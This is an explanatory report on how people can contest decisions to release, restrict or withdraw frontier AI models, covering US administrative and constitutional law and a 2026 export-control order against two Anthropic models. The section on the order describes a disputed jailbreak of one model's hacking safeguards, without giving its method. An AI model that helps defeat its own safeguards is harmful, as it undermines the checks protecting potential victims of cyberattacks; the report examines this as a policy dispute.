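# Reasons and appeals for decisions to deploy or restrict frontier AI models

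## What deployment decisions are and what it takes to contest them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. A deployment decision is a decision by a company or a public authority to release, limit, delay or withdraw an AI model. It can suddenly change which AI tools a hospital or a bank can use, and it can expose people to risks they have never heard of. The people affected often get no reasons and have nowhere to appeal. Contestability is their ability to learn the reasons for a decision, answer them and have someone else reconsider it.

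Legislators need a more precise definition than "most capable". California's 2025 frontier AI law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead has the director of the National Security Agency designate "covered frontier models" according to their cyber capabilities, using a classified benchmark.

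A developer can count a model's training operations before training begins, whereas it cannot check itself against a secret test. But the count is a poor measure of danger. De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer can keep a training run just under the threshold, that better algorithms get more capability from the same computation, and that adjustments after training can change what a model does while adding little computation. De Mooy would keep a public threshold only to decide which models get a closer look, and would use testing to judge their risk.

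### Which decisions, and who makes them

Public release is the familiar form of deployment, but a company can also release a model only to selected users. The Information reported that Anthropic did this in April 2026, sharing its Mythos model with chosen partners and keeping it from the public. A company can also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are out. The copies can't be recalled after that, so a challenge to an open release has to come before the release.

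Internal use is easier to overlook. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* described Anthropic's researchers using Mythos, and its publicly available sibling Fable, to automate much of their own AI research, while built-in safeguards stopped outside customers from using Fable for the same work. This internal use was a decision to put a powerful model to work, even though it offered nothing to anyone outside the company. The California law defines "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. But it also requires large developers to explain how they review risks before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The remaining deployment decisions are delay and withdrawal. The public may never learn of a delay, since a company need not announce that it is holding a model back, but a withdrawal affects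 everyone who has built something on the model.

A company can make any of these decisions alone, as with Mythos in April. A public authority can also order or request one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and Anthropic withdrew both for everyone because it had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Two weeks after that order, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and added that the company did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

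Government orders and requests differ greatly in law but may differ little in practice. An order has a date, a signatory and some claimed legal basis, all of which a court can examine. When the government makes a request, the company formally makes the decision, so a challenger may find no government act to contest. Executive Order 14409 is framed as a request throughout. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and a closing clause denies everyone any right enforceable in court. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only". De Mooy guesses that companies go along because they think resistance would hurt them more than compliance. That is hard to prove from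 outside, but a company that had just watched a competitor lose two products to an order had reason to weigh the consequences of resisting.

### The steps of a contestable decision

Seven things have to be in place before anyone can contest a decision properly. They have to come in order because each one supplies material for the next.

1. A published standard sets out beforehand what will lead to clearance or restriction, which prevents officials or executives from inventing the test once they know whose model it is.
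2. Notice lets people know that a decision is coming or has been taken, so that they do not discover it only through its effects.
3. Access to the evidence prevents a factual mistake from surviving merely because nobody outside could see it.
4. Written reasons, connecting the evidence to the standard, prevent a phrase such as "national security" from standing in for an argument.
5. A hearing, on paper or in person, prevents the first version of the facts from winning by default.
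6. Review by someone else prevents decision-makers from being the only judges of their own mistakes.
7. A remedy, such as lifting a restriction or pulling a model back, prevents a successful challenge from changing nothing.

De Mooy asks for most of this from the US framework. Reviewers would have to finish within a maximum period, choose from a short list of outcomes (proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay, or restriction under a named legal authority), and explain their choice in writing. The developer would receive the evidence and the reasoning, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to another government authority. De Mooy argues that a developer cannot challenge a determination it does not understand, which seems right.

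Two parts of the proposal are more doubtful. De Mooy describes these as minimum rights that regulated companies already have everywhere else, including under export controls. This overstates the protections under export controls, where the Commerce Department can send a company an is-informed letter, a notice that it now needs an export licence for a named item, which takes effect at once and without public rulemaking. De Mooy would also clear a model by default when the review period runs out. This protects developers from officials who stall, but it leaves the public bearing the risk if the evidence is still unclear on the last day.

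### The two bodies of US law

Most of the American law on these steps comes from two sources. The first is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. An agency making a general rule must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and explain the final version, unless it can show good cause for skipping those stages. The Act requires much less when an agency decides a single case, such as whether one company may offer one model. Unless another statute calls for a formal hearing, an agency that turns down an application must give the applicant little more than prompt notice and a brief statement of the grounds.

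The Act's stronger protection is court review after the agency has decided. Judges apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, asking whether the agency considered the relevant factors and connected the facts to its choice. They normally base this on the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided. Congress can exempt a programme from parts of the Act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the US might license AI models, urges Congress to exempt such a scheme from notice-and-comment rulemaking.

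The constitutional guarantee of due process is older and takes precedence over any statute. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without fair procedure, and the Fourteenth does the same for the states. Mark and Scher summarise its core requirements as notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker, with a balancing test to decide how much of each a case requires. But the guarantee protects only what a person already has a claim to. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university let a teacher's one-year contract lapse without explanation. The Supreme Court held that the teacher had no entitlement to a second year, and so no right to a hearing. A year earlier, in *Bell v. Burson*, the Court had ruled that Georgia could not suspend a driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be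 liable.

It is unclear which of these cases an AI developer resembles. If the government shuts off a company's licensed model, the company seems to be in the Georgia driver's position. A company waiting for permission to release a new model seems more like the teacher, though Mark and Scher think the money already spent on the model could support a claim. They advise legislators to state exactly when an entitlement begins. They also expect courts to let the government act before holding a hearing when the danger is imminent, as courts long ago let officials seize diseased food.

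Free speech law may add a third set of requirements. Mark and Scher write that if releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a burden of proof on the government. They doubt that the First Amendment covers model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds the question open and would include these protections either way.

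Neither the Act nor the due process guarantee applies to a private company's own decisions, so a developer that releases a model over its safety staff's objections does not have to give anyone a hearing under either.

When a decision can be challenged, the value of the challenge depends on the reviewer's powers. In judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful and reasoned. In a merits appeal, a body reconsiders the decision and may replace it with its own. Suppose an agency blocks a model because its tests suggest the model can break into well-defended networks, while the developer's tests suggest it cannot. A reviewing court would ask whether the agency addressed the developer's tests and explained why it preferred its own. If the agency had ignored them, the court would usually send the matter back, and the agency could block the model again with a better explanation.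 A merits appeal body would look at both sets of tests and decide for itself whether the model should be released. It would need technical staff to do that well, which few courts have.

### Two errors and who complains about them

A decision-maker can go wrong by blocking a safe model or by releasing a dangerous one. When a safe model is blocked, someone is likely to complain almost at once, because the developer knows what happened, has lost revenue, holds the technical evidence and can pay lawyers. Others may also object. IAPP reported that after the June order, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. CEPA argued that the cut-off, which came without warning or a transition period, had hurt network defenders. Customers of a withdrawn model find out about the decision when the product stops working.

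A wrong release has no such complainant, because the developer wanted it and any harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. California's law shows the scale of harm that worries legislators. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Before such an incident, nobody can identify the victims. Afterwards, they or their families would have to learn that a model was involved, trace it to a developer, and find out that someone had weighed the danger and released the model anyway.

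Sometimes they could not find out at all. A public release in California comes with a published report, in which large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. But according to AGORA's text of the law, large developers send summaries of their assessments for internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those summaries are exempt from the public records act.

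Blocking a safe model also has silent victims, because the people who would have benefited from it will never know. But the developer has similar interests and will make the case for them, while the victims of a bad release have no equivalent advocate.

If only developers may appeal, appeals can correct decisions that wrongly block safe models but not decisions that wrongly clear dangerous ones. Suppose a regulator makes ten errors of each kind, and appeals correct half of the wrong blocks. The regulator's decisions are then more accurate overall, but two-thirds of the remaining errors are clearances of dangerous models. Officials who dislike losing appeals also have a reason to clear models, because no one will appeal a clearance.

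### Why people want contestability, and what worries them

The most practical argument for letting people contest these decisions is that it makes them more accurate. Developers know things about their models that officials do not, and outside researchers know about attacks that developers have missed. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes the June order as resting on contested technical facts, and hearings are meant to resolve that kind of dispute.

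Accountability is a separate concern from correctness, because a decision can be correct and still be subject to no control. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* described the June measures as a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access, away from open politics. Four months later, the administration had still not published its framework, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington intends to switch models on and off.

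Another argument for giving reasons and allowing appeals is equal treatment. The digital rights group EFF accuses the administration of having "repeatedly singled out one AI company" for arbitrary rules. Mark and Scher think a constitutional equal-protection claim by a developer would almost certainly fail, so equal treatment would depend mainly on published standards and written reasons, which let people compare one company's case with another's. The last argument is that people whose work or safety depends on a decision are owed an explanation and a chance to reply, even if the reply changes nothing.

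Requiring reasons and allowing appeals raises concerns about secrecy, speed and regulatory capture. A full account of why a model is dangerous could show an attacker what to try and reveal what the government can detect. Following procedure may also take too long when a danger is moving fast. According to Mark and Scher's timetable, an agency that wants to ask ten or more companies a standard set of questions may need 208 days to get the request to the White House budget office, which can then take another 60.

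Capture occurs when a decision-maker is steered towards the interests of a regulated company or a political patron. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) finds the conditions for capture in Executive Order 14409. The order leaves "trusted partner" undefined and has officials design the framework with AI developers, but mentions no other group. Large companies that are sure of their access to the White House may prefer this discretion to binding rules. Appeals could add to their advantage if only the largest developers can afford to bring them.

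## The 2026 US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Rozenshtein notes that the government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. Outsiders learned of the government's reasoning mainly from leaked letters, competing statements to the press and a congressional hearing.

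### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with added safeguards against hacking. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, officials changed their minds within three days.

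At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a later lawsuit over the government's AI rules. Anthropic shut off both models worldwide.

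Lutnick partly relented on June 26 in a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to foreign nationals working for them or for Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks and wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and access returned on July 1.

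Some limits remained after the government lifted its restrictions. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes the final letter, in which Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would still go only to approved US organisations, a limit that the government had first ordered and Anthropic now agreed to.

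The June 30 letter also let a powerful model back onto the market, and people who feared the model had as much reason to want an explanation as Anthropic had on June 12. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns before the partial return of Mythos 5. Anyone who believed the government's original account of the danger had little basis for judging whether that danger had passed.

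### Two accounts of one jailbreak

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein summarises the government's case as made by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or pull the model. He claimed that the jailbreak gave users "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. On this account, the government imposed export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

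Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that had found a few minor vulnerabilities. According to the company, the government knew about these vulnerabilities before Fable's release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability, which defenders used routinely.

An evaluator could have tested much of this disagreement by giving GPT-5.5 the same tasks and comparing the results. If GPT-5.5 had done as well, restricting only Anthropic's models would have achieved little, since an attacker could have switched products. The messages between Anthropic and the officials would probably show whether the company refused to fix the problem. The government may sometimes have to act before anyone can check such things, which is a reason to check them soon afterwards.

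### What an is-informed letter does

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what US companies may send abroad. The bureau can immediately impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it a confidential "is-informed" letter. It has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and they often precede public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A chipmaker that receives one can still sell to everyone else, whereas Anthropic's letter covered every foreign national.

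Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user, or serve a military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of this provision odd, because the restriction applied to people of every foreign nationality and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), finds some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given reports of the models' hacking abilities, but notes no known precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

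The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

### Whether using a model is an export

Both provisions apply only if there is an export. A Fable 5 user types a prompt and receives an answer over the internet, but the model itself stays with Anthropic. This raises the question of whether Anthropic has exported anything.

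Sending the model's weights to a user in another country would clearly be an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). A rule about weights could therefore plausibly cover Anthropic's foreign engineers who work with them directly, but it would not apply to ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

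To reach customers, the government has to argue that using a model amounts to receiving it. Its earlier positions conflict with that argument. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote access to cloud software as not being an export when the underlying technology isn't transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely rely on these opinions and that they remain on the bureau's website. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. And in January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if the law already covered remote use.

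The government has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. A rival could copy much of a model's ability this way without ever seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review counters that the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code, the version that programmers write, from them. If the possibility of slow reconstruction does not make a program a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

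Rozenshtein raises the other reply, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This seems the better argument, but it would support restricting only dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models as a whole, even for a foreign user who wanted help with a spreadsheet. To justify that broader restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which brings the argument back to the disputed jailbreak. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside.

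### Twelve questions from Congress

On June 18, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), is a good list of what a reasoned decision would have contained. The table groups the questions and shows what had become public by mid-July.

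| What the members asked | What had come out |
|---|---|
| Which laws authorised the letter, and did the department follow the procedure attached to them? | Two provisions, and an official's statement that is-informed letters need no interagency review |
| What facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use? | A stated risk of diversion, with no particular use identified |
| Which tests supported the decision, and who ran them? | A reference to the department's AI testing centre |
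| Could other models do the same things, and had the department judged them by the same standard? | A general assurance that the government assesses frontier models independently |
| When did officials first raise the problem, and did Anthropic get the evidence and a chance to fix it? | Sacks's account of a request and a refusal |
| What would end the restriction, how soon, and who would decide? | Lutnick's finding of "appropriate safeguards", without details |

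The official was Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security. He told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off. The government can therefore review a single proposed sale more carefully than the decision to require a licence for the product.

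Kessler's answer also leaves part of the members' question open. They had pointed out that section 4817 requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. The bureau can skip those steps when it sends an is-informed letter, but this does not show that it can skip them when it also relies on section 4817.

Kessler was asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. He would not confirm or deny that the executive had raised concerns, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". He said another part of the Commerce Department did such assessments and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. The evaluation may have been sound, but a developer cannot respond to it just by knowing which office does such work.

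The question about equal treatment matters because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials may have had a good technical reason for the difference, and publishing a standard would have been the easiest way to show it. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau could do so by identifying the technical features that worry it and putting them in a temporary category of the control list, where every developer can read them.

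The lack of conditions for lifting the order probably hurt Anthropic the most. With written conditions from the start, Anthropic could have fixed what was required and asked for the restriction to end. Instead it had to negotiate, in what Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described as intense daily talks. It ended up promising to coordinate with the government on future models, which goes well beyond fixing one jailbreak. Written conditions would also have made it easier to see whether the government was asking for more than the danger required.

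### The voluntary order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which contained a voluntary framework and a disclaimer of mandatory licensing. The disclaimer, in section 3(c), limits only what officials may do under that part of the order, so the letter did not formally contradict it. Lutnick acted under export control law, which the order did not change.

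Under the order, once the government's 30 days of early access end, a developer may share the model with "trusted partners" that it and the government have selected together. Just Security points out that the order doesn't limit how long the partners' early access lasts or set terms for giving anyone else the model. A model could in principle stay with the government and these partners indefinitely.

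OpenAI began a limited launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. The company had given the government the names of the partners who would get the model first. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. The request held back the general release of GPT-5.6 for at least 12 days, while the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days.

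OpenAI called its limited launch a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability, and a careful developer might choose to start with a small group anyway. Still, the order against Anthropic was a warning to other developers, as Kessler, the official who controls exports, came close to admitting in July. He told the House committee that any company that stayed outside the executive order's process now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" for restricting its models. His description of the alternative makes it hard to call the process voluntary.

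### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to turn this arrangement into a framework, and they met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. A White House official explained that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would broadcast them to everyone.

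Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to people briefed on the framework, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but not open models. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", so a developer just behind the leaders might not know whether it applied to them.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records unless an exemption applies. On September 1 it sued four agencies to get a faster answer. It asked only for the text of the framework, the terms, the participants and the legal authority, not for the classified tests or thresholds. In its complaint, it argues that secret rules disable the usual checks on government, because courts cannot review an action they cannot identify and companies left out of the programme cannot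 find out why. It adds that new models appear every few weeks, so an answer at the normal pace of litigation may describe decisions that no longer matter.

In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly". On October 30 the government refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claims that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. That claim is hard to reconcile with the account of the official who described the framework as unclassified in August, since the national security exemption protects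 only properly classified records.

Another 28 of the records are messages, nearly all of them emails, dated June 25 to September 17, in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release. The government says it is withholding them because the names come from confidential customer lists. An organisation that was denied early access might never learn that officials had made a decision. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withheld records.

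The administration has meanwhile been more open about what it wants companies to do. On September 29, six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a public, voluntary accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). On December 3, the companies and the chairs of the president's AI task force set deadlines under the accord, including the end of December for hiring outside safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Hiring auditors does not oblige the government to explain its own decisions, though the auditors may well catch dangerous models.

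### When a request becomes coercion

The Supreme Court's decision in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) helps show when a government request becomes unlawful pressure. A Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young readers. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it had a duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions. Police officers then visited a distributor to ask what it had done, and the distributor stopped selling the books. The state argued that the commission had only given advice and had no power to ban anything. The Court held that the commission's conduct was censorship in practice, and objected that nobody got notice or a hearing before a book was listed. The publishers brought the case, although the notices had gone to the distributor.

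In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had privately offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency on other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade companies, but they may not use threats against one party to suppress another's speech. Courts distinguish persuasion from threats by looking at the official's power over the company, the wording of the message, any mention of consequences and how the company understood the message.

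OpenAI's case shows some of these signs. The Commerce Department had power over the company's exports and had just used the same power against a competitor. Altman's message showed that the company would have preferred an open launch. But the wording of the request is not public, and Kessler's remark about tools came too late to have influenced OpenAI in June, though it would be better evidence in a dispute about a later model.

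A larger difficulty is that both cases concern speech. Rhode Island objected to what the books contained, and the NRA said that New York wanted to punish its advocacy. Officials who hold back a model because it can break into computer networks are not obviously suppressing anyone's views, and it remains unsettled whether releasing a model is speech. The two decisions would help a challenger much more if officials demanded political changes to a model's answers as a condition of release, which the Center for American Progress fears could happen in secret. Against an ordinary security request, a challenger would probably have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that act, courts normally review only final agency actions with legal consequences, and the government would reply that a request has none.

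An order gives a court something definite to suspend, but someone challenging a request must first prove that there was a threat, often with evidence held by a company that does not want to antagonize its regulator. GPT-5.6 was cleared in 12 days, before most lawsuits would have moved past their opening filings. OpenAI also chose to disclose the request. If it had only announced a later launch date, outsiders would not have known there was anything to contest.

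## What an adequate statement of reasons contains

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that denies a request has to give only a brief statement of the grounds (5 U.S.C. § 555(e), 2011), and it can omit even that if it is affirming an earlier denial or the grounds are obvious. The section covers only denials, so an agency that grants a request does not have to give reasons under it. The section probably did not cover Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 12, because Anthropic had not asked him for anything.

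Courts have developed a more demanding duty to give reasons in cases reviewing agency decisions. These cases would not directly support a claim against Lutnick, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the Act. But they are still the best guide in US law to what belongs in a statement of reasons, which is the decision-maker's written account of the facts, standard and reasoning behind the decision. One court has already found the Pentagon's reasons for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk inadequate.

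### Reasons given at the time

The basic rule comes from a dispute over preferred shares in a utility holding company. The company's managers bought 12,407 of the shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission approved a plan that made the managers give up those shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company. It found no fraud, and relied on rules that courts had developed for people in positions of trust.

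In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that the judge-made rules the Commission had relied on did not forbid a company's managers to buy its stock during a reorganisation. The Commission also argued in court that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict approach. That may have been a better argument, but the Court refused to uphold the Commission's order on that basis because the Commission had not relied on it when it made the decision.

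A court can therefore uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. By contrast, Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and affirm lower-court judgments that reached the right result for the wrong reason. Courts are stricter with agencies because Congress gave certain policy choices to the agency, and a judge who supplied the missing reason would be making the choice instead. Justice Frankfurter (1943), who wrote the *Chenery* opinion, added that the Court did not require polished prose.

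An agency that gives no reasons creates a different problem. In the late 1960s, the Secretary of Transportation approved a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis. Federal law barred him from funding a road through a park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative, but he did not explain why he thought there was none. When conservationists sued, the government defended the decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit. In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Justice Marshall found the affidavits inadequate and told the lower court to examine the full administrative record.

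Marshall did not require formal findings, but warned that without them a judge might have to question the officials in person. Officials have a selfish reason to record their findings when they decide, since a challenger would then need strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour to have them questioned.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to reasons given after the decision. In 2017 the department ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. It relied on the attorney general's view that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary gave several more reasons. The Court held that the department could elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision, but could not attach new reasons to the old decision.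 Otherwise the public could not tell whether officials had acted on the stated reasons or had found them convenient in court.

A court applying this rule to the June 12 order would check whether the Commerce Department already had the risk evaluation that Kessler, the head of export controls, mentioned in July. It would give little weight to anything officials thought of after June 12.

### Airbags and seatbelts

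The leading case on the quality of reasons concerns a car safety rule. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything. Carmakers could choose airbags or automatic seatbelts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

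The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981, however, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly belts that drivers could easily detach and leave detached. The agency decided that it could no longer predict a significant increase in belt use and that the uncertain benefit did not justify a cost of about $1 billion. It repealed the requirement, and insurers sued.

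Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, set out the test courts still use. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It normally fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

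All nine justices faulted the agency for not considering a requirement that cars have airbags. The agency still believed that airbags worked, so if detachable belts were the problem, requiring airbags was an obvious solution. Yet it had not written a single sentence about this option. The car industry's lawyers offered reasons for rejecting it, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but under *Chenery* these came too late. White did not require agencies to consider every imaginable alternative, but this one was already part of the agency's own rule.

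The justices split five to four on whether the agency had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. Surveys had found that people with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as people with manual ones. But the drivers in the surveys were not typical, and their cars would not start unless the belts were fastened. White left the agency to judge how far such results would generalise, but faulted it for overlooking inertia. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so people who wore belts only sometimes might well leave it attached. White wrote that an agency may act under serious uncertainty, but has to do more than say "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more.

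This case was a challenge to the removal of a safety rule. The industry argued that courts should review a repeal as lightly as a refusal to regulate, but the Court disagreed. The same test could therefore apply to an agency that lifts restrictions on a dangerous model, if someone can get the case before a judge. In the Fable 5 dispute, a failure to consider blocking only the dangerous uses would be the equivalent of the missing airbag analysis.

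### When officials change their minds

For years the Federal Communications Commission tolerated isolated swear words on television, but in 2004 it announced that even one could break its indecency rules. Justice Scalia (2009), in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, found the change adequately explained. An agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and have good reasons for it, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

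The order against Anthropic may have involved both. If the government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, as a person close to Anthropic said, officials should have explained what they learned over the next three days. Customers had also begun to build on the model. In the DACA case, the Supreme Court faulted the department for failing to weigh people's reliance on the programme or consider keeping the protection from deportation while ending the associated benefits. An agency withdrawing a model could likewise consider a transition period or continued access for some customers.

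Scalia also distinguished between evidence that an agency could easily get and evidence that nobody could get. The FCC did not have to run a controlled experiment that exposed children to swearing. Likewise, an AI regulator cannot prove in advance that a model will cause a disaster, and a court should not expect it to. But the regulator can usually run the same test on two models, and it should have a good explanation if it does not.

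### The European duty

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees good administration, also obliges EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. Jerry Mashaw's *Reasoned Administration* (2007) describes reason-giving as a common and important feature of the EU and US administrative systems.

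Article 296 would require reasons for an EU decision to clear a model as well as for one to block it, whereas section 555(e) applies only to refusals. EU courts ask whether the explanation allows the people concerned to understand the decision and judges to review it. They generally expect the reasons to come with the decision, although the necessary detail depends on the context. The European rule is better for people who worry about wrongful releases, since they can at least read why officials thought a model was safe.

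### What reasons are for

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If an official restricts a model "because it can break into company networks", the reason applies to every model that can do the same. The official is then committed, at least provisionally, to treating those models the same way or explaining why not.

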